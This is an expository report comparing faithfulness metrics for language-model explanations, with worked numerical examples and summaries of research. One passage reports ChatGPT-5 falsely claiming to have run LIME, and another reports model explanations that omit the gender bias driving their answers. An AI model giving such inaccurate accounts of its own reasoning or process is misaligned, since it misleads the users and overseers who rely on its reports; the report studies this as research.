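# Do faithfulness metrics for language-model explanations agree? Attribution scores, redacted inputs and counterfactual edits

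## Three kinds of explanation and what it means for one to be faithful

A language model can classify a film review as positive, or advise an employer against a candidate, without showing what its answer was based on. It computes the answer using billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. An explanation is a short account meant to provide those reasons, such as a list of the words that mattered most or a sentence in which the model justifies its answer. It is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what the model's output depended on. Researchers measure this with various procedures called faithfulness metrics, each of which gives an explanation a score or a pass/fail verdict.

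Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on how researchers evaluate explanations of language-processing systems. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces humans. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains a separate text generator on explanations that people have written, and attaches it to a classifier. The generator will learn to produce explanations people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties them to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They think this may be the worst case, since a clumsy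 explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man and the other a 26-year-old woman, each with a line or two about skills and character. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped only the genders, so a model that relied only on age and skills should now have preferred the younger man. It chose the woman again, 70% of the time. In both versions, most of its explanations cited skills, traits and age, and none mentioned gender. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and gender's influence shows only when the two versions are compared.

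### Why there is no answer key

Nobody can look up which explanation of a model's answer is the faithful one. Human graders can't supply the key, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would have no need of them. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-labelled data for a related reason. The words that people mark as decisive in a review show what people think the model should use, and the model may have used something else, particularly when its answer is wrong. (A faithful explanation of a wrong answer exposes the bad reason for it, which is often why someone wanted the explanation.)

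Human labels can still measure plausibility. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four models to pick out the words behind their answers and compared these with the words that human annotators had marked. On English sentences from film reviews, agreement was mostly moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They tested faithfulness separately, by intervening on the input.

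An explanation can help its user without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

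Access to the model's internals is of limited help. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that methods comparing an explanation with internal activity usually have to assume which internal states are relevant. Since no one can observe the true reasoning directly, Sun regards all current metrics as proxies. This also makes it hard to train a model to explain itself better. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) needed faithful explanations as training examples but had to use what they call pseudo-faithful ones, built around the single word that, when hidden, most reduced the probability of the model's own answer.

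Researchers can observe a model's behaviour by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output, and recent definitions of faithfulness reflect this. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input, though they consider this requirement incompletely specified. Their definition makes faithfulness a matter of degree, which is important because any explanation short enough to be readable leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that a determined critic can always find an input on which a given method fails, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is than whether it is faithful. In practice, people often have two explanations of the same answer and want to know which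 to believe.

### Attributions, redaction explanations and counterfactual edits

Explanations come in many forms, including free-text justifications and step-by-step reasoning. An advantage of the three forms discussed here is that a researcher can turn each into a changed input and run the model again. Doi and colleagues illustrate all three with the sentence "I hate waking up early", which a model classifies as negative.

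An *attribution* gives each input word an importance score or lists the most important words (here, "hate"). An explanation's *rationale* is the set of words it picks out, often the few with the highest scores.

A *redaction explanation* is a copy of the input in which the model has hidden the words it considers important, such as "I [REDACTED] waking up early". *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) treats this as a less common variation on attribution. In both cases, the prompt asks for the words needed to determine the sentiment. For an attribution, the model lists the words and a program then hides them, whereas for a redaction explanation the model hides them itself as it copies the text.

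A *counterfactual edit* is a small change to the input that is meant to change the answer. It may add new words, as in "I love waking up early". In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama2, an open model from Meta, rejected a candidate for a senior software job. When asked for a minimal edit to the CV that would change the answer to yes, it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. If the edit is faithful, the biology degree was one reason Llama2 rejected the candidate.

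An edit and an attribution imply different things about the model, even when they involve the same word. The attribution "hate" implies that the model needed that word. The edit implies that replacing it with "love" is enough to reverse the answer, but doesn't show what would happen if the word were deleted. In practice, the two often pick out different words. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 to decide whether two database records described the same thing, and to give both an attribution and a counterfactual edit. For word-level explanations, on average no more than 5% of the words a model changed in its edits were among those it had scored as most important. Such low overlap seems a bad sign but isn't strictly a contradiction, since a word can matter a good deal to an answer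 even if no change to that word is enough to reverse it.

These explanations also differ in who produces them. A *self-explanation* is one that the model writes about its own answer when someone asks. A *post-hoc method* is an algorithm outside the model that computes an explanation from the model's outputs, gradients or attention. Sun lists the main families of post-hoc methods for attribution:

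- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace one word at a time and record how much the output changes.
- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word.
- LIME queries the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results, whose coefficients serve as the scores.
- Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average what a word contributes across many combinations of the other words.
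- Attention-based methods read the scores off the weights with which the model combines information from different words.

There are post-hoc methods for counterfactual edits too. They typically keep modifying the input until the answer flips.

A self-explanation takes almost no extra computation, because the model can write it in the same reply as the answer. Methods that perturb the input have to query the model many times, but Teofili and colleagues found that they scored better. They removed the supposedly important parts of each input bit by bit and measured how well the model still performed, so lower scores mean a more faithful explanation. Post-hoc attributions stayed below 0.1, while self-explanations ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the post-hoc methods chose their words by perturbing inputs and the metric also graded them by perturbing inputs.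 The result doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Brandl and Eberle used gradient-based methods on tasks such as sentiment classification and checking claims about climate change. They found that self-explanations picked out words the models relied on, whereas the post-hoc attributions tended to stress formatting and structural tokens.

Asking a model how it arrived at its explanation isn't reliable either. When Teofili and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5, its replies usually said that it had run LIME and gave the formulas. It had not run LIME, and several replies described the scores as "illustrative placeholders".

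### One review, two explanations

An invented example illustrates the difficulty, and this report uses its made-up numbers throughout. A sentiment model reads the review "Slow, but wonderful and superb" and assigns "positive" a probability of 0.90. It answers "positive" when that probability is above 0.50 and "negative" otherwise. Here is how it responds to the review and seven altered versions.

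| Change to the review | Text the model reads | Probability of "positive" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow, but wonderful and superb | 0.90 | positive |
| Hide "but" | Slow, [REDACTED] wonderful and superb | 0.30 | negative |
| Hide "wonderful" | Slow, but [REDACTED] and superb | 0.80 | positive |
| Hide "wonderful" and "superb" | Slow, but [REDACTED] and [REDACTED] | 0.15 | negative |
| Keep only "but" | [REDACTED], but [REDACTED] [REDACTED] [REDACTED] | 0.40 | negative |
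| Keep only "wonderful" | [REDACTED], [REDACTED] wonderful [REDACTED] [REDACTED] | 0.85 | positive |
| Change "wonderful" to "awful" | Slow, but awful and superb | 0.45 | negative |
| Change "but" to "and" | Slow, and wonderful and superb | 0.70 | positive |

Two explanations are on offer for the original answer. Explanation A names "but". Explanation B names "wonderful". Which is more faithful?

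Most people would find B more plausible, since "wonderful" is praise and "but" is a conjunction, but that isn't evidence either way about this model. The evidence for A is that hiding "but" turns the answer negative, while hiding "wonderful" barely affects it. This may be because "superb" makes up for the loss of "wonderful". Hiding both words lowers the probability to 0.15, while "wonderful" on its own still gives 0.85, which supports B. The last two rows also seem to support B, because swapping "wonderful" for "awful" reverses the answer and swapping "but" for "and" doesn't. However, replacing "but" with a marker has a much larger effect than replacing it with "and", which raises the question of whether the model is reacting to the missing word or to the marker. All of these observations are correct, but choosing between A and B requires deciding which of them should count, and how much.

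A separate, better-known problem is that explanation methods tend to pick out different words for the same answer. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared several post-hoc methods and found a mean rank correlation of only 0.27 between their word rankings, where 1 would be identical order. The correlation fell to 0.11 on DistilBERT, the more complex of their two models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often run into such conflicts at work. This disagreement needn't mean that any method is wrong. Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings may be equally faithful, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the methods often compute different quantities.

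Two methods can produce different explanations of the same output, and the faithfulness metrics used to choose between those explanations can disagree too. The rest of this report is about disagreement between metrics. Shanklin and colleagues define its sharpest form, in which two metrics strictly rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Since the model, the review and the two explanations are the same for both metrics, the reversal has to come from what each metric counts as evidence.

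## Scoring a word ranking by removing or keeping its top words

Most faithfulness metrics for attributions change the input based on the words an explanation ranks highest, then check how the model's answer changes. They differ in which words they remove and what they record afterwards. Those two differences are enough to make the metrics disagree about the film review.

In the formulas below, x is the input, R is the rationale and p is the probability the model gives to its original answer, even if removing words changes which answer it gives. For the review, p(x) = 0.90.

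### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. Agreement with those marks only measures plausibility, so they added two metrics that look at the model instead:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the explanation found all the words the model needed. If it did, the model should lose confidence when those words are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency tests whether the chosen words are enough on their own. If they are, the model should stay about as confident as before, so a low score is good. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident after the supposedly important words were removed, which DeYoung and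 colleagues call counterintuitive.

Explanation A names "but". Its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Explanation B names "wonderful". Its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so A is clearly better on the first metric and B on the second.

A full attribution scores every word, so someone has to decide how many of them belong in R. One option in *ERASER* is to take as many words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The other is to repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results:

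average comprehensiveness = ⅕ × the sum, over the five cut-offs q, of [p(x) − p(x without the top q% of words)]

Average sufficiency works the same way but keeps the top q% instead of removing it. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses this version. The formula in *ERASER* divides by six, apparently because it includes a zeroth step at which R is still empty. That step adds the same amount for every explanation of a given output, so it can't change which explanation scores best, but scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

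Averaging makes the result depend less on any one cut-off, but it helps little with short texts. Suppose each cut-off removes at least one word and fractions are otherwise rounded down. In a five-word review, the first four cut-offs then remove only the top word, and the last removes the top two. A ranking that begins "wonderful, superb" scores (4 × 0.10 + 0.75) / 5 = 0.23. A ranking that begins with "but" scores 0.60 at each of the first four cut-offs, so it averages at least 0.46 whatever its second word is. The average therefore depends mostly on the top word, and A still scores better.

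### Waiting for the answer to flip

A drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.60 is invisible to someone who only sees the model's answer. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, therefore also looked at label flips, which they describe as a more immediately visible change. There are two common metrics of this kind:

- The top-word flip metric is 1 if removing the highest-ranked word changes the answer, and 0 otherwise.
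- The flip fraction is the smallest share of the words, removed in order of rank, that changes the answer. Lower is better, and an explanation scores 1 if the answer never changes.

Removing "but" changes the model's answer to negative, so A scores 1 on the top-word metric and 1/5 on the flip fraction. Removing "wonderful" doesn't change the answer, so B scores 0 on the top-word metric. If B ranks "superb" second, removing both words flips the answer, and B's flip fraction is 2/5, which is also worse than A's.

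The top-word metric is quick to compute but crude. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that removing the top word flips the answer at most 14% of the time, even with recent explanation methods. The other 86% or more of explanations all score 0, so the metric can't separate them. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) also measured the flip fraction because they thought a single word was not always a realistic explanation. On one dataset of long medical texts, their modified attention method needed 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average to flip an answer, compared with 220 for the comparison method.

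Whether the answer flips depends on more than the explanation. If the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.51, the answer stays the same, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it. Chan and colleagues also point out that models have a default answer. If a model answers "positive" when given an empty input, removing words from a positive review may never flip the answer, however good the ranking is.

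### Using the scores as well as the order

The metrics so far need only a ranking or a set of words. Three others use the attribution scores themselves, which estimate how much each word matters, for example 0.60 for "but" and 0.10 for "wonderful".

Two of them come from an explainability toolkit that Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe. For the first, which Chan and colleagues abbreviate to CORR, a program removes the most important word, notes the probability of the original answer, puts the word back, and moves on to the next. It then computes

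CORR = −ρ(scores, probabilities)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Removing an important word should leave a low probability, so the raw correlation for a good explanation is negative. The minus sign turns this into a metric where higher is better. Hiding "but" leaves 0.30 and hiding "wonderful" leaves 0.80. On those two words alone, CORR is 1 for any attribution that scores "but" higher and −1 for any that scores "wonderful" higher. (Two points allow no other values. The real calculation uses every word.)

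The second, monotonicity or MONO, runs in the other direction. It starts from an empty input and adds the words back, from least to most important. Arya and colleagues say the probability should rise throughout. Chan and colleagues turn this into a number:

MONO = ρ(scores, probabilities just after each word returns)

For a ranking that begins "wonderful, superb", the probability rises from 0.15 to 0.80 to 0.90 in the last steps. The ranking therefore scores well on MONO, even though it gets the worst possible score on the two-word version of CORR. The scores differ because CORR removes each word from an otherwise complete review, while MONO measures what a word adds when more important words are still missing. Arya and colleagues expect a steady rise only if the features are independent, which the words in a sentence are unlikely to be.

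The third metric is infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Let I be a random change to the input and φ the list of scores. Then

infidelity = the average over I of [I·φ − (p(x) − p(x − I))]²

If each word is either present or absent, I·φ is the sum of the removed words' scores, which is the drop the explanation predicts. The actual drop is p(x) − p(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. Yeh and colleagues built on an earlier metric, CORR, which measures the correlation between the two drops. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score leaves CORR unchanged but can greatly increase infidelity.

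Infidelity can't be used to grade A and B as they stand, because each gives a word without a score. An explanation also doesn't do better on infidelity for finding the most influential word. An attribution that gives "wonderful" a score of 0.10 exactly matches the effect of removing only that word.

Assigning accurate scores is harder when words are hidden together. Suppose that hiding "superb" alone also leaves the output at 0.80. Hiding either word alone then lowers the output by 0.10, but hiding both lowers it by 0.75. Scores of 0.10 each match the single removals exactly but predict a drop of only 0.20 for the joint removal. Scores of 0.375 each match the joint removal but overestimate the single ones. With equal weight on all three tests, the best compromise is about 0.28 each, with an infidelity of 0.034, and no pair of scores brings the infidelity to zero.

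Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the test removes one word at a time, the explanation with the least infidelity is the list of individual drops. If it removes random groups of words, chosen with particular probabilities, the best explanation is the list of Shapley values. So two people who both use infidelity could disagree about which attribution is faithful because they chose different removals.

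CORR and MONO also take much more computation than comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which need at most five altered inputs each. CORR and MONO need one per word, an average of 193 for the IMDB film reviews that Chan and colleagues used.

### Redundancy and interaction

Here are the scores for the two explanations of the review, leaving out the metrics that need more information than they provide.

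| Metric | Better when | A: "but" | B: "wonderful" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.60 | 0.10 | A |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.50 | 0.05 | B |
| Top-word flip | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Flip fraction (B continues with "superb") | lower | 1/5 | 2/5 | A |

The three-to-one majority for A means little, because the three metrics that favour A all remove the top words and leave the rest, so they rely on much the same evidence. Only sufficiency keeps the top words and removes the rest.

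Two features of the review produce the reversal. One is that "wonderful" and "superb" are redundant. Removing "wonderful" lowers the model's output by only 0.10 while "superb" remains, and removing "superb" as well lowers it by another 0.65. Comprehensiveness for one word therefore makes "wonderful" look almost irrelevant. Sufficiency avoids this problem because it removes "superb" along with the other words.

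The other feature is an interaction. "But" contains no praise, and on its own it gives "positive" a probability of just 0.40. What it does in this sentence is reduce the weight of "slow". Without it "slow" counts in full, and the probability falls to 0.30. Sufficiency misses this, because once "slow" is gone there is nothing left for "but" to act on. (This is the natural reading of the invented numbers, leaving aside any effect of the marker.)

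If a model answers "positive" when the input contains either of two words, each word is sufficient but not necessary. If the model requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient. No single ranking can represent both cases accurately, and real sentences mix them. Longer rationales help with redundant words. For example, removing "wonderful" and "superb" together lowers the probability by 0.75, more than removing "but" does. However, this requires knowing in advance which words to group.

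Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found both patterns in models trained on real data. They scored rationales marked by human annotators rather than produced by an explanation method, but the calculation is the same. In one example, a Wikipedia comment contained two insults and the annotator had marked only one. When the model was given only the marked words, its confidence that the comment was an attack stayed the same. When those words were removed, its confidence fell by only 0.001, because the other insult remained. The rationale therefore scored perfectly on sufficiency but very poorly on comprehensiveness.

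Another case paired a sentence about a man who sits on a couch with one about a man lying down on it. Removing the marked words lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.999, almost the best possible comprehensiveness. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.998, almost the worst possible sufficiency. Carton and colleagues class this as a failure of the metric, because the words should be enough and the model hasn't learned the rule. That makes sense if the aim is to judge the human annotation. But if the aim is to find out what this model relied on, the poor sufficiency score looks correct, because the model's answer did depend on the other words.

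Carton and colleagues also looked for these patterns across whole datasets by randomly dropping words from each rationale and measuring how fast the two scores got worse. The rationales contained a lot of redundancy in three tasks that involve classifying a single text, including two on film reviews. In three tasks that involve comparing a text with a claim or question, words were more likely to depend on each other. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that six datasets is not many, but the results suggest that one-word comprehensiveness will tend to score good explanations too low, those of sentiment in particular.

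Their last example is a harmless comment in which the annotator had marked nothing. The model answered "no attack" even for an empty input, so an empty rationale earned almost perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues compare each score with the *null difference*, p(x) − p(empty input):

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without R)] / null difference

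normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(x) − p(R alone)] / null difference

This makes scores easier to compare across models and classes. It doesn't change which of two explanations of the same output scores higher, because it divides both scores by the same number. However, cutting scores off at 0 and 1 may create ties.

### How often the two metrics part ways

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency already conflict in the results of *ERASER*, although DeYoung and colleagues say little about it. They compared attributions from attention weights, gradients and LIME. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, as the text reports, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency in five of the seven, by at most 0.015. LIME had the best score of the three on both metrics in six datasets. So the metrics mostly agreed about which method was best and disagreed about second place. This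 is roughly what one would expect if both metrics can detect large differences in quality but each has its own bias that affects how it ranks methods of similar quality.

Averages over a dataset can hide much sharper conflicts between metrics on single sentences. Chan and colleagues open with an example from a film review: "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked four explanations of a small neural network's classification of this sentence by sufficiency and by flip fraction.

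| Explanation method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by flip fraction |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Saliency map (gradients) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

LIME ranks best by one metric and worst by the other, and word omission does the reverse. Word omission scores each word by taking it out alone, yet it comes last on a metric that also works by removing words. Redundancy may again be the reason. If either "amazingly" or "well" is enough to support the prediction, taking out only one changes little, so both get low scores, and a program that removes words in order of score reaches them late. This is a guess, because Chan and colleagues don't give the scores behind the ranks.

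They chose the sentence to motivate their study, and it doesn't show how common such reversals are. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the flip metrics because those two more reliably score real explanations above random ones. That recommendation doesn't help when the two recommended metrics conflict, as they do on the review. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can conflict.

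### Conflicts of name and sign

Some apparent disagreements are only differences in definition. Carton and colleagues deliberately reverse sufficiency, defining it as 1 minus the drop in probability, so that a faithful rationale scores high on both metrics. They also count negative drops as zero. The rationale with one of the two insults scores 1.0 in their paper and would score about 0 by the formula in *ERASER*. A reader who interprets their 1.0 by *ERASER*'s formula will mistake the best possible score for a very bad one. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) describes sufficiency as how much the answer changes when only the most important words remain, but doesn't say that less change is better.

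Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, appear to swap the names of the two metrics. Their text says that sufficiency comes from removing the top-ranked word and comprehensiveness from removing the context around it, which is backwards. But the equations directly below follow *ERASER*. When they discuss their results, they treat a sufficiency near zero as the usual sign of a faithful explanation, which is also standard, but then again describe comprehensiveness as the effect of the context. This is most likely a slip in the prose, and it matters little here because they ran this check on models that had learned nothing from deliberately random data, and all the scores lie between −0.07 and 0.01.

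In the same passage, Kamp and colleagues describe the change in the probability of the *correct* label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use the label the model *predicted*. The two labels are nearly always the same for an accurate model but often differ for one that guesses at chance. When they differ, the score based on the correct label measures the change in probability of an answer the model didn't give.

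Different metrics sometimes have the same name. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), "sufficiency" is the extent to which two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Higher is better, and measuring it doesn't require removing any words. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), which deals with images, lists two metrics called monotonicity, the Arya version and one that uses the uncertainty of the probability estimate. It also notes that some researchers use "deletion" for what others call pixel flipping.

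### When English explanations raise one score and lower the other

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) contains both conflicts that are a matter of labels and conflicts that are not. The experiment tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The tasks were logical inference (e-SNLI), fact-checking (FEVER) and hate-speech detection (HateXplain). Each model had to give a label, copy the input words that supported it, and write a short explanation in either the input language or English. The copied words stayed in the original language in both conditions.

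Banerjee and colleagues use the standard names, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but compute both from labels instead of probabilities. Comprehensiveness is the share of inputs whose label changes when the cited words are masked. Sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when everything else is masked. Higher is better for both.

When the models had to explain their answers in English, comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while accuracy hardly changed in any of them. For Qwen on the Hindi inference task, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461 and sufficiency rose from 0.253 to 0.387. The largest relative fall in comprehensiveness was for Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, from 0.579 to 0.101, while sufficiency there rose from 0.334 to 0.612. By contrast, Llama's scores for Arabic hate speech changed by less than 0.02.

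The abstract says that English explanations are less grounded in the model's prediction by both metrics, but by the paper's own definitions, only comprehensiveness got worse. In the main text, Banerjee and colleagues argue more carefully that evidence that is sufficient but not necessary is a sign of after-the-fact rationalisation, in which the model cites something that would justify the label without having depended on it. That may be so, but redundancy produces the same pattern, as it does with "wonderful". A model that cites only one of two good reasons in the input hasn't necessarily made anything up.

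Another possibility is that labels are more stable under masking in general when the explanations are in English. A sufficiency of 0.253 means that masking everything except the cited words changed the label 74.7% of the time. With English explanations, this rate fell to 61.3%, and the rate for masking the cited words fell from 71.9% to 46.1%. Both rates fell in all 24 combinations. If the models had merely started to cite less important words, the more important ones would have been left in the rest of the text, and masking the rest should have changed more labels.

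Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also add up to between 0.8 and 1 in 50 of the 54 pairs that Banerjee and colleagues report, which means that masking the cited words changed the label nearly as often as masking everything else. The scores may therefore partly reflect how easily any masking changes the model's label. If the request for an English explanation was still in the prompt when the model read the masked text, it might have made the label less likely to change, whichever words the model had cited. Masking equal numbers of random words under both instructions would help to separate this effect from a real change in the evidence.

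## Asking a model to redact its own input and testing the result

Most metrics for attributions need the probability the model gave to its answer. Many chat models (language models trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation) give outsiders only text, not probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the model how confident it is and use its reply, or look only at which answer it gives, as a self-consistency check does.

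### Asking the model for its confidence

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews, score the importance of every word and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. They used this confidence score wherever the formulas call for a probability.

ChatGPT favoured round confidence values, which were often too coarse to show the effect of deleting a single word. Its confidence didn't change for 82.6% of words when it had to explain before classifying, and for 54.5% when it classified first. For example, it gave 0.90 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". Its confidence stayed at 0.90 without "ever", fell to 0.80 when "greatest" was also deleted, and was still 0.80 when little more than "One of the movies" remained. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model can guess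 the missing words, or that it overlooks gaps the way people overlook typos.

Such insensitivity can make a metric useless. One metric in the study, a relative of CORR, compares an explanation's ranking of the words with the effect of deleting each word alone. Occlusion, another name for word omission, ranks the words by exactly that effect, so it should score a perfect 1. It scored 0.00 with one prompt and −0.02 with the other, because so many words tied and a program broke the ties at random.

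The other metrics didn't separate the explanations well either. With the explain-first prompt, occlusion, LIME and ChatGPT's own scores all had comprehensiveness values between 0.15 and 0.19, even though the words they ranked as important differed greatly. Huang and colleagues suggest that all three explanations may be mediocre, or that the metrics may be unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. The occlusion result supports the second possibility, at least for metrics that delete one word at a time.

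Finer numbers would still have been hard to interpret. A stated confidence is text the model generates, so it may not match the probability the model assigns to the label. It may also not be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 0.9 confidence may not be right 90% of the time. The figure may not even have always meant the same thing in this experiment. The prompt asked for confidence in the chosen label, and ChatGPT gave 0.70 when it classified a complaint about a film whose star spends it in a coma as negative. But it gave 0.00 to a review of a "hideous, confusing spectacle", which looks more like a score for how positive the review is.

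A sentence with half its words missing may not have a clear sentiment, and without guidance ChatGPT also sometimes declined to answer. Huang and colleagues therefore told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. This filled the gaps in their data, but it forced ChatGPT to guess when "I can't tell" might have been the most informative answer.

One test, which depends less on fine differences in confidence, deletes all the top words together and checks whether the classification flips. When ChatGPT simply listed the most important words, deleting them flipped the classification 34% of the time with one prompt and 31% with the other.

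### The check step by step

Madsen and colleagues dispense with confidence figures and let the model say that it can't answer. Their self-consistency check for attributions and redaction explanations has five steps, shown here for sentiment:

1. **Classify the text.** The model answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". The prompt mentions that [REDACTED] may stand in for some words, although the text is still complete.
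2. **Ask for an explanation.** In a new session, the model either lists the most important words or returns a copy of the text with those words redacted. In both cases, the prompt asks for words without which the sentiment can't be determined.
3. **Build the redacted input.** If the model gave a list, a program replaces the matching words with [REDACTED]. If the model redacted the text itself, its copy is ready to use.
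4. **Classify the redacted text.** This takes place in a third session, with the same prompt as in step 1.
5. **Compare the answers.** If the model can no longer classify the text, the explanation counts as faithful. Otherwise it counts as unfaithful.

A model's score is the share of its explanations that pass. Counterfactual edits go through the same three sessions, but an edit passes if it produces the intended new answer.

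The new sessions are important because a model with the original text still in its context might answer from that. The model also writes its explanation without its earlier answer in context, so it has to predict which words would affect the answer of a fresh copy given the same text. Madsen and colleagues used a setting with little randomness, so the copy would usually give the same answer, but they ran each prompt only once.

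Using one prompt for both classifications matters because a new answer could otherwise be due to a change in wording between steps 1 and 4 rather than to the missing words. Huang and colleagues point out that changing the instructions effectively changes the model. ChatGPT classified 92% of their sentences correctly when it only had to classify them, 88% when it also had to explain its answer afterwards, and 85% when it had to explain first.

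Step 5 is complicated by the four possible answers: "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". The worked examples in the appendix count "unknown" as a pass and an unchanged answer as a failure. Taken literally, the rule also fails an explanation if hiding its words turns "positive" into "negative", because the model has still classified the text. A change to "neutral" would fail for the same reason, even though "neutral" reasonably describes a review that has lost all its praise and criticism. A looser rule would count any change of answer as a pass, as the label-flip metrics do.

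### Running the check on the film review

The model in the invented example can output only "positive" or "negative", never "unknown", so an explanation can pass only if a label flip counts as a pass. Under that rule, explanation A passes because hiding "but" changes the output to "negative". Explanation B fails because the output stays "positive" when "wonderful" is hidden. These results match those of comprehensiveness and the flip metrics, which also hide the chosen words.

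If the model could also answer "unknown", and only that answer counted as a pass, an explanation that names both "wonderful" and "superb" would probably fail even though it had found all the praise. Hiding those words leaves "Slow, but" and a probability of 0.15 for "positive", so the model would probably answer "negative". To pass, the explanation might have to hide "slow" as well, the one word that counted *against* the original answer. Under this strict rule, the check tests whether an explanation includes everything that bears on the sentiment, for or against. That matches the prompt in step 2, but not what most people mean by the reasons for a positive answer.

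Like the label-flip metrics, the check ignores any change in probability that leaves the answer the same. Madsen and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, but they say a model's text output doesn't let them measure degrees for a single explanation, so they can give only an average over many.

### Which models and tasks Madsen and colleagues tested

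They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Classify the sentiment of a film review | 25,000 |
| bAbI-1 | Say where a person is, given a few simple artificial sentences | 1,000 |
| MCTest | Answer multiple-choice questions about a story | 600 |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph | 277 |

The researchers tested five open models: Llama2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They could in principle have read these models' probabilities, but they wanted a method that would also work on closed models. They didn't test ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI kept updating them, which would have made the results impossible to reproduce, and because OpenAI's licence terms might have made the researchers financially liable for unflattering findings.

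Madsen and colleagues kept only the items that a model had classified correctly and dropped replies in which it refused the task. They excluded wrong answers because of a problem with counterfactual edits. If a model misclassifies a positive review as negative and is then asked to edit the review to make it negative, it could return the text unchanged and pass. Attributions and redaction explanations don't have this problem, but the filter applies to them too, so none of the scores cover wrong answers. Each model is also scored on a different subset of the data, which Madsen and colleagues warn makes comparisons harder.

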